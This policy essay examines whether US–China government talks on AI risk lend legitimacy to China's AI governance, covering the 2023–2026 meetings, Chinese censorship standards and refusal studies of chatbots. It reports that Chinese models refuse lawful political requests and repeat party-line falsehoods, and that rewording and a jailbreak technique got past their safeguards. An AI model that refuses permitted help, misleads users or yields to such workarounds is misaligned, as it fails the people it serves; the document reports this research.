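# Whether US–China talks on AI risk lend legitimacy to China's model of AI governance

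## Which talks between Washington and Beijing are in question?

Some critics object that American officials present China to the world as a responsible AI power when they discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence with Chinese officials. These critics say the talks also make China's AI rules, which require companies to censor what their systems write, look acceptable to other countries, and they see this as a reason against holding the talks.

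This is the legitimacy objection. Legitimacy here means an audience's belief that an actor or its rules are rightful, and the objection conflates two forms of it, standing and validation. A government has standing when other governments treat it as a power whose consent matters on a subject. It has validation when others treat its domestic AI rules as acceptable or worth copying. Suppose two governments agree to telephone each other whenever an AI system breaks out of a test environment. Each has given the other standing, because the warning line needs both of them to work, but neither has commented on the other's laws. One would be giving the other validation if it later told its parliament that the other's ban on chatbots criticising the ruling party was a sensible safety measure.

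The dispute is about official talks, in which people speak for their governments. Diplomats also call these Track I, as distinct from Track II, the unofficial talks between scholars, former officials and business people. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI in national security for seven years, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Another Track II group discussed semiconductors, AI and mobile networks in October 2025, and its recommendations for both governments appear in the *Consensus Agreement* (2025) from the National Committee on United States–China Relations (NCUSCR), a New York nonprofit. Both dialogues continued through a period when the governments held no AI talks. Their members can commit only themselves, so these dialogues confer much less standing than a meeting of governments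 does.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima, 2023–2024

On 15 November 2023 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at the Filoli Estate in Woodside, California, two weeks after Chinese officials had attended the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. They agreed to set up government talks on AI. Each government then published its own account of the meeting, known as a readout, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, compared the two. In the American readout, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese readout was vaguer and listed AI beside subjects such as counter-narcotics, though the state news agency also published a separate bulletin on the agreement, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (Xinhua, 2023). Neither government made clear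 what form the talks would take.

The delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The fullest list of who came is in the American readout, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led a team from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired, according to the Chinese readout that the newsletter Geopolitechs translated. His delegation drew on six bodies:

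- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which does the state's economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission

These officials were senior but well below the rank of minister. The Cyberspace Administration polices online content in China, and its presence at the only session the two governments held under Biden gives the objection some force. But the White House also recorded in the same readout that the American side had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", which weakens the objection. Washington treated China as a government it had to talk to, while publicly criticizing its use of the technology.

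The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project after the talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese side used the talks to protest against American export controls on AI chips. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment attributes the poor result to a mismatch between the delegations. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he describes American technical experts who wanted a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks, and Chinese foreign-policy officials who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). China did also send its science and industry ministries, which complicates this account a little. The mismatch probably lay in who led the Chinese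 delegation and what they wanted from the talks.

At their last meeting as presidents, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which the White House announced in writing. This remains the two governments' most specific joint statement on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander caution against overstating its significance, since neither side made its own restraint depend on the other's and the diplomatic negotiations were about the timing and setting of the announcement. China still gained standing as one of two nuclear powers whose assurance on the matter Washington had sought, though the statement has no bearing on how China regulates chatbots.

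### Two years without a session

No second round followed. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration stayed lukewarm about the dialogue, according to Geopolitechs, and dealings over AI were mostly about chips and computing power. AI Safety China, a newsletter that follows Chinese AI safety policy, describes a two-year freeze in which the governments did not formally discuss AI risks (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The freeze continued even after the agreement that was supposed to end it. On 3 September 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the international security centre at Tsinghua University, wrote for Tsinghua CISS that the last official AI dialogue had been the one in May 2024.

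MacCarthy and Schonander date the change of mood to 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown security holes in software and that it would not release the model to the public. A criminal group with such a tool would threaten both countries, a concern US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised in May.

### Beijing, May 2026

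Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed, in answer to a question at a press briefing, that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The state news agency Xinhua published his answer as *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came from television interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practice to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Trump was less enthusiastic, telling Fox News it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", though he added that he did want some.

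Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they did not. In July, Reuters reported that talks were planned for September, ahead of Xi's visit to the United States, with Bessent leading for Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relays that report and describes the meeting as the first of its kind under Trump.

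### New York and Washington, September 2026

AI was an item on a trade agenda when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The Chinese account, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gives several lines to economic questions and one sentence to AI. According to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an agency report, the officials discussed a channel through which each side could raise concerns about AI. The participants, who included a vice-premier and a cabinet secretary, far outranked the department head and special envoy at the Geneva talks. But they were economic officials, and the Chinese account does not show that AI specialists came with them.

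Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Beijing issued its own text the next day. The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the short AI passages from both. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents. The two passages are nearly identical except for the name of the technology, which the Trump administration now calls "super intelligence". They are the closest the two governments have come to an agreed text on AI since Lima.

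The passages commit each side to talk and to keep a communication channel open. They neither describe nor approve of either country's domestic rules, so any validation that came out of the September summit must have come from elsewhere. They also omit most of the details the channel would need to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

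It is not entirely clear when the dialogue began. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which suggests that they count the New York conversation as the first. But at a Foreign Ministry briefing on 8 October, reported in Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a Bloomberg journalist asked when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, did not correct the premise or give a date, and suggested asking the Chinese department responsible.

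### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit. Nine days earlier, in a speech in New York, Bessent predicted that the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

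The main source for what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen is a television interview with Bessent. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that no AI system should carry out major military action on its own (Reuters report, published as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, though that statement was in writing. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

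Accounts of the rest of the conversation differ. BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two men agreed on basic safeguards. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they set out contrasting approaches, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi calling for the technology to stay under human control. Both accounts may be accurate if the safeguards were loose enough.

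It is unclear whether the dialogue held the session promised for November. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as pending, with no public word on who would staff the incident channel. The Reuters report on Shenzhen covers a conversation between the two presidents and mentions no separate meeting of delegations. The governments may count that conversation as the promised exchange, which would be consistent with Bessent's speech. If so, its one specific result on AI risk is the understanding about military decisions that Bessent described. If the delegations did meet separately, the outcome was not public by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

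## What is China's model of AI governance?

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its governance model is a collection of regulations, technical standards and guidance that government agencies have issued since 2022, usually for one kind of product at a time. The party-state sets the industry's goals, and the Cyberspace Administration of China does most of the regulating. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the agency the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

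The main regulation for chatbots is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven agencies signed it, and it took effect on 15 August 2023. It applies to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public there are exempt, however capable the model is.

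### From training to release

Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires a company that wants to release a chatbot to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of virtues. It bans obscenity and content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also requires the company to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and copyright. It does not set a threshold for how much forbidden material counts as a violation.

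The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied figures in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published that February and usually cited as TC260-003. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025 and kept most of the figures. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but companies have good reason to comply because regulators use it when they register and test chatbots.

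Both standards require the company to check its training data twice. The first check covers each source, such as a website or an open dataset. If more than 5% of a random sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. For example, a company that sampled 1,000 pages from a news site would have to drop the site if 51 or more contained such information. Neither standard sets the sample size.

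The second check concerns the data as a whole. Staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be clean. Software must also check at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of what it checks must be clean. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) merge this check with the first and describe a test that is in neither standard. Their version samples 4,000 items and bars a source if more than 5% are bad.

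"Illegal and unhealthy" content covers much more than politics. The standards list 29 kinds, including nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. A website could therefore fail for hosting pirated novels as well as for publishing dissident writing. The remaining eight kinds come under "socialist core values". Three of these are plainly political (subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability), while others, such as "false and harmful information", are vague enough to be used politically. The standards also require companies to keep a list of banned keywords, with at least 200 for each of these eight kinds, compared with 100 for each kind of discrimination.

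Next, the company tests the model's answers. It compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks: the 29 kinds of bad content, plus inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Staff ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

Two further tests, each using at least 300 questions, measure how often the model refuses to answer. In a sample of 300, it must refuse at least 285 questions from a list it should not answer, and no more than 15 from a list it should. The second list must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refused every political question would fail. This pushes companies towards models that discuss Chinese politics in approved terms.

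The company can then apply to register. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures, the provider of a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia.

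Although TC260-003 allowed companies to do their own assessments, regulators also test models directly. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, cite Carnegie Endowment research on special teams from the Cyberspace Administration that audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. They also describe an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025. The agency later reported that the AI company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

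After launch, the company must label generated images and video and monitor what its users type. If it finds a user doing something illegal with the chatbot, it must act, for example by warning or suspending the user, keep records, and report the case to the authorities. TC260-003 set the threshold for acting against a user at three forbidden inputs in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets each company choose and publish its own threshold.

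The 2025 standard made some rules stricter. It now applies the 4,000-item check separately to text, images, audio and video, and adds duties for models that run on a user's own phone or computer. But it also dropped TC260-003's clause on extreme risks, which told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. The clause had no test or pass mark, so removing it probably changed little in practice. Even so, the standard Chinese chatbot companies now follow contains less on the subject of the US–China talks than the previous one did.

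### How much do Chinese models censor?

Chinese models refuse political questions far more often than American ones. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, a hundred times each. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. Asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time.

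About 22% of the answers DeepSeek did give were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

General caution does not explain these results well. On 30 less sensitive topics, Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap between Chinese and American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on material from Wikipedia between July and September of that year. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, but DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on topics such as political persecution and freedom of speech in China.

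*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise evidence, from an experiment on newer models. It tested them with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when the activity was in China, 24% when it was in a foreign democracy and 29% when the place was fictional. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities.

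In the same experiment, the models refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors were more concerned with preventing crowds from forming than with silencing complaints. The models are cruder than those censors, however, as they refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

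Slant is harder to measure because someone has to decide what counts as a party line. NIST, the US government's standards institute, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. It later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. NIST belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI, and the ratio for DeepSeek doesn't show how common such answers were. The difference between Kimi's Chinese and English results is more informative because it comes from a single model.

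None of these studies proves that regulation causes the censorship. Pan and Xu say so, though they consider regulation a likely factor. Training data could also be responsible. Fortune (2026) reports on a Nature study that found several American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. American models also showed a weaker version of the pattern that Liu and colleagues found, refusing 23% of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy.

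Liu and colleagues also measured how much more often Chinese and American models refused harmful political requests than other harmful requests. The two groups differed by 18 percentage points on this measure, but with only eight models, the gap could easily be due to chance. About a quarter of the possible ways to reassign the country labels among the models gave a gap at least as large. The evidence that Chinese models treat China differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are unusually likely to refuse political requests about any country.

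### Rules that are not about censorship

Much of China's model resembles consumer protection regulation in Europe and the United States. The Interim Measures require companies to handle complaints and to get consent before using personal information. Under the 2025 standard, users must need no more than four clicks to opt out of having their conversations used for training. Services suitable for minors must let parents set limits, such as a cap on screen time.

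Several provisions also help against fraud. Using a chatbot to run a scam is illegal, so the provider would have to act and report the case. The standard includes the unauthorised use of someone's likeness among the risks to test for. According to Wong and Fedasiuk, Chinese standards now also require visible labels and hidden metadata on generated text, images, audio and video. The labels warn people that a video of a relative asking for money may be fake.

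The newest rules concern AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Five agencies published them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Providers must assess the safety of their service and report to the provincial cyberspace authority before launch, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, a briefing by the American law firm Latham & Watkins. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) names emotional dependence among the problems that led to the rules.

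The companion rules are also political. Their draft barred content that endangers national security, according to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

China addresses extreme AI risks mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer describe it as non-binding guidance. It covers nearly thirty risks, and they regard its discussion of catastrophic ones as a real advance on the first version, from 2024. The Framework warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends keeping sensitive data on those subjects out of training. For loss of human control, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations. It acknowledges that criminals could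 turn open models, which anyone can download and modify, into malicious ones, but recommends little beyond better assessment of security flaws.

Some evidence suggests that strict content rules do not make a model safe in this wider sense. When NIST used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in the political restrictions. When they reworded requests that Chinese models had refused in English, the models gave the requested help in about three-quarters of cases.

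### Beijing's case for its rules

The Chinese government presents its approach as a balance between growth and order. Article 3 of the Interim Measures commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security" and to regulating services tolerantly and cautiously, according to their type. The Measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of citizens and organisations. Three years later, officials gave nearly identical aims for the rules on anthropomorphic AI (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

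The government added an international argument for Framework 2.0. The Cyberspace Administration promised that the document would advance cooperation on AI safety and help share the technology's benefits worldwide (its statement appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*). An expert told China Daily that the Framework brought China closer to international norms and offered "a China solution to global AI governance". Sheehan and Singer still think its main audience is domestic, partly because officials released it during China's annual cybersecurity week and took a different initiative to the United Nations the following week.

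The Chinese government openly treats political control as part of keeping the country safe. Critics agree that the system works this way but object to it. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that ideological control is central to what Beijing means by AI safety. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) adds that the government does respond to social harms, but on its own terms and without independent groups that could press it to do more. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) sees more value in the rules, writing that China controls information "for both political repression and genuine social ills" and that other countries can learn which of its methods work.

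### Sorting the rules

The main provisions fall into three groups: content control, ordinary consumer protection and extreme-risk safety. Many of them also serve a second purpose.

| Provision | Main purpose | Second purpose |
|---|---|---|
| "Core socialist values" and the bans on subversion and separatism | Content control | None |
| Screening of training data | Content control | Consumer protection, through privacy and copyright; potentially extreme-risk safety |
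| Tests of answers and refusals | Content control | Consumer protection, through the checks for discrimination and inaccurate advice |
| Registration before launch | Content control | Consumer protection |
| Suspending and reporting users | Content control | Consumer protection, by stopping fraud |
| Labelling | Consumer protection | Content control, since labels make political satire easier to find |
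| Limits for minors | Consumer protection | None |
| AI companion rules | Consumer protection | Content control, at least in the draft |
| Framework 2.0 on weapons | Extreme-risk safety | None |
| Framework 2.0 on human control | Extreme-risk safety | Keeping AI under the party's control |

The content rules are the most developed, with legal force, numerical tests and regulators who check the results. Consumer protection rules also have legal force, but the extreme-risk provisions are mostly advice. This limits what talks on extreme risks could directly validate, because China has few binding rules on the subject for an American official to endorse. That could change quickly. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its Framework into binding standards much faster than the United States would, and ten days after the Framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard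 on grading AI risks.

Validation is more likely to come through the rules that serve both censorship and safety, most clearly the screening of training data. A filter that removes accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre can also remove stolen medical records, and the Framework also recommends excluding weapons data from training. An American official who praised China's data screening as a precaution against bioweapons would also be praising a tool of censorship, even if unintentionally.

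## How could talks confer legitimacy, and who says they do?

The legitimacy objection mostly concerns something less direct than open praise for China's rules: the meetings themselves may change what people believe about China, even when nobody in the room mentions Chinese law. For this to be a good reason to avoid the talks, six things have to be true:

1. Beijing wants other countries to recognise it as a responsible AI power.
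2. The talks give Beijing a signal of that recognition, which it can show to others.
3. Some audience concludes from the signal that China's AI rules are acceptable, and not only that China is important.
4. That belief changes what the audience does. For example, a government copies the rules or stops criticising them.
5. The change would not have happened without the talks.
6. The harm outweighs the reduction in risk that the talks bring.

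Step 1 is not strictly necessary, since talks could improve China's reputation even if Beijing didn't care about it. But a government that wants recognition will work harder to present a meeting as a sign of it. Step 3 separates standing from validation, since a foreign minister might consult Beijing more often about AI because of the talks and still reject its content rules.

### Legitimacy and status in international relations

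Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, asked why states follow international rules when no central authority can force them to. His three explanations were coercion, self-interest, and legitimacy, which he defined as an actor's belief that it ought to obey a rule or institution. No foreign government has to obey China's AI rules, but some audiences may still consider them legitimate while others do not. Because legitimacy in this sense is a belief, American negotiators cannot simply grant it, and a critic of the talks has to say whose beliefs the talks would change.

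A government might copy China's registration rule because a Chinese company built its data centres and supplied the paperwork. Under Hurd's distinction between motives, that government has acted from self-interest, and it may think no better of China's rules than before.

Standing is closer to what other scholars call status. Larson and Shevchenko (2010) argued in *Status Seekers* that China's wish to restore its great-power status, damaged by the repression at Tiananmen, has shaped its foreign policy since the Cold War. They drew on social identity theory from psychology, which holds that people want their own group to compare well with others. On this theory, a country seeking status can imitate the leading powers in order to join them, compete with them directly, or claim distinction in another field. Chinese AI diplomacy has elements of all three. Officials attend summits hosted by Western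 governments, companies try to match American models, and Xi promises AI training to developing countries.

Larson and Shevchenko argued in a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center that the desire for status can motivate China and Russia to take on more responsibility for global governance. Critics object that the talks raise China's standing, but if Larson and Shevchenko are right, American negotiators could offer that standing in exchange for safer conduct. The brief's evidence is from the 2000s, however, and doesn't show what Beijing would offer in return on AI.

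### Does Beijing want recognition, and do talks supply it?

There is reasonable evidence for step 1. A Chinese commentator quoted in Asia Times says Beijing only wants to use the dialogue to gain a fairer voice in global AI governance. But recognition is probably not its only motive. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, says he thinks Beijing mainly sees such talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. Beijing also has reservations about the talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that they could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

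One way to tell whether Beijing wants recognition or only warnings of accidents would be to offer it a channel that neither side announces. The channel could still carry warnings but would bring little recognition, so Beijing would have much less reason to accept if recognition was its aim.

Step 2 is easier to establish because American officials have sent the signal. When Bessent announced the talks in May, he said that "the two AI superpowers" were going to start talking, the news site Domino Theory reported. China's Foreign Ministry used a similar phrase, "leading AI powers", according to The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make America a 'loser'* (2026). Both phrases give China standing, but they describe the power of its industry and not how the government regulates it.

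### Whose minds would the talks change?

Step 3 is harder to show, and how hard depends on the audience. Western publics and experts could mistake a shared vocabulary for shared rules. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, including the security of the ruling party. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed an AI safety pledge. Scott Singer described it as evidence of a surprising consensus with American developers.

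China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that ten of those companies also contributed to China's 2025 chatbot standard, which includes tests for violations of socialist values. One set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. The project's researchers also asked Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and said the government was working hard to preserve the cultures of all ethnic groups.

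A reader who sees both governments endorse "AI safety" could easily miss this difference. But the article doesn't show that many readers have come to approve of China's rules. It criticises Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for seeing Chinese and Western concerns about AI as converging. Both were writing about which risks China takes seriously, and someone can agree with them on that while detesting the censorship. The article supports dialogue on catastrophic risks.

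Third countries matter more because their governments can copy China's rules. A Southeast Asian minister who reads about a US–China channel for AI incidents learns that Washington takes Beijing seriously, but the announcement gives her little reason to think Washington also approves of China's banned-keyword lists. She might think so if American officials began to praise Chinese regulation, or if Chinese diplomats told her that the two powers now agreed on how to govern AI.

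State media can present the talks to Chinese citizens as proof that foreigners respect their government. It would be hard to tell whether this worked, because people who can be punished for criticism may appear to approve of their government's AI rules whether or not any talks take place. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries that Wang cites, 69% of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, but Wang warns against reading such figures as consent. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised a proposed national system of online identification, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

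The last audience is the engineers and officials who negotiate international technical standards. Wong and Fedasiuk cite Chinese government figures showing that China submitted 505 proposals to the two main international standards organisations in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet. They acknowledge a debate over whether such numbers reflect technical skill or a drive for volume. Either way, China can submit proposals without talking to Washington, and committee members have their own technical and commercial reasons for accepting or rejecting a draft.

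### From belief to conduct

Wong and Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, give the most detailed account of how China's AI rules could spread. They say China can write its preferences into international technical standards, promote regional agreements such as its plan with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) for an AI safety network, or export rules along with equipment. They consider the last route the most important. Since 2017 Chinese firms have invested in or won contracts for more than $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries. Governments that buy Chinese data centres and take advice from Chinese consultants may adopt Chinese-style rules "simply out of convenience".

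In Hurd's terms, convenience is self-interest, so the route that Wong and Fedasiuk consider most important could operate even if no foreign government thought better of China's rules. Controls can also spread inside a product, without any government adopting a rule. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on an Alibaba model, that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

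The harm would be considerable if the rules did spread. Wong and Fedasiuk point out that an American company in a country with Chinese-style data audits would have to build a separate censored model, leave the market, or comply and accept the damage to its reputation. Google faced a similar choice with its search engine in China, which it agreed to censor in 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

But other countries do not always support the rules China proposes. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* gives the example of a treaty on weapons in outer space, which China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. Few countries took it up, and even governments that wanted binding rules on space weapons did not support it.

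Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, describes a route that does depend on belief. He was writing about the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese-led body in Shanghai that 29 countries founded in July 2026. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that institutions change what counts as best practice by bringing governments together, training officials and setting technical standards. Member states can then promote China's approach in more influential forums. This is a plausible version of steps 3 and 4, but it requires years of contact with officials from many countries. The US–China dialogue involves only two governments, and neither is training the other's regulators. In the same publication, Veronika Blablová doubts that even WAICO will spread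 norms mainly through documents, and expects infrastructure and cheap Chinese models to matter more.

The other change in conduct, muted criticism, is more closely connected to the talks. American negotiators who wanted a second meeting might choose not to raise censorship at the first. In Geneva in 2024, they complained about China's misuse of AI, but the AI passage in the White House's list of results from September 2026 contained no such complaint. This is weak evidence that the US held back criticism to keep the talks going, because the Trump administration may have had other reasons for leaving it out.

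Step 5 concerns what would happen without the talks, and Beijing could still seek recognition through the United Nations, WAICO and its own conferences. Step 6 requires weighing Beijing's gain in prestige against any reduction in risk, which is a very different kind of benefit. In July, former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A warning that stopped one serious cyberattack could outweigh a good deal of added prestige for Beijing. But if the talks achieve nothing, even a small gain in China's reputation would count against holding them, so the legitimacy objection is strongest when the dialogue is mostly ceremonial.

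### Who makes the objection?

Wang comes closest to making the legitimacy argument against the official talks. At the end of her June 2026 article on China's AI debate, she warns that negotiating as if Beijing's stated priorities were the concerns of everyone in China "risks reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices." But her concern is about how Washington negotiates, and near the start of the article she calls some cooperation on catastrophic AI risks necessary.

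A week later the Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) cited Wang's article and urged policymakers to approach cooperation with "clear-eyed caution". The foundation, an American group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, did not ask Washington to refuse the talks, but it said that agreements on AI safeguards must not mean ignoring censorship, surveillance and repression. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who worked with the foundation on a report about AI and repression, also fear that China's idea of AI safety will spread. They recommend that democracies refuse to buy politically filtered models and require companies to disclose hidden censorship (Open Forum's *'AI safety' also means protection from authoritarian abuse*).

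Caster makes this objection explicitly, but about Serbia rather than the United States. He accuses Serbia, a founding member of WAICO, of "lending early legitimacy" to a body that exists to normalise Beijing's alternative to rights-based rules. But Serbia joined an organisation that China leads and that promotes a Chinese approach to governing AI, whereas the United States agreed to exchange views and keep a communication channel open.

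American critics came close to this objection in April 2026, over an unofficial event. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI with two Chinese experts: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who chairs a government-backed committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding how America handles AI, according to Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said Americans should not partner with the Chinese Communist Party in such discussions. A columnist for Townhall, a conservative website, objected to the "platforming" of Chinese representatives.

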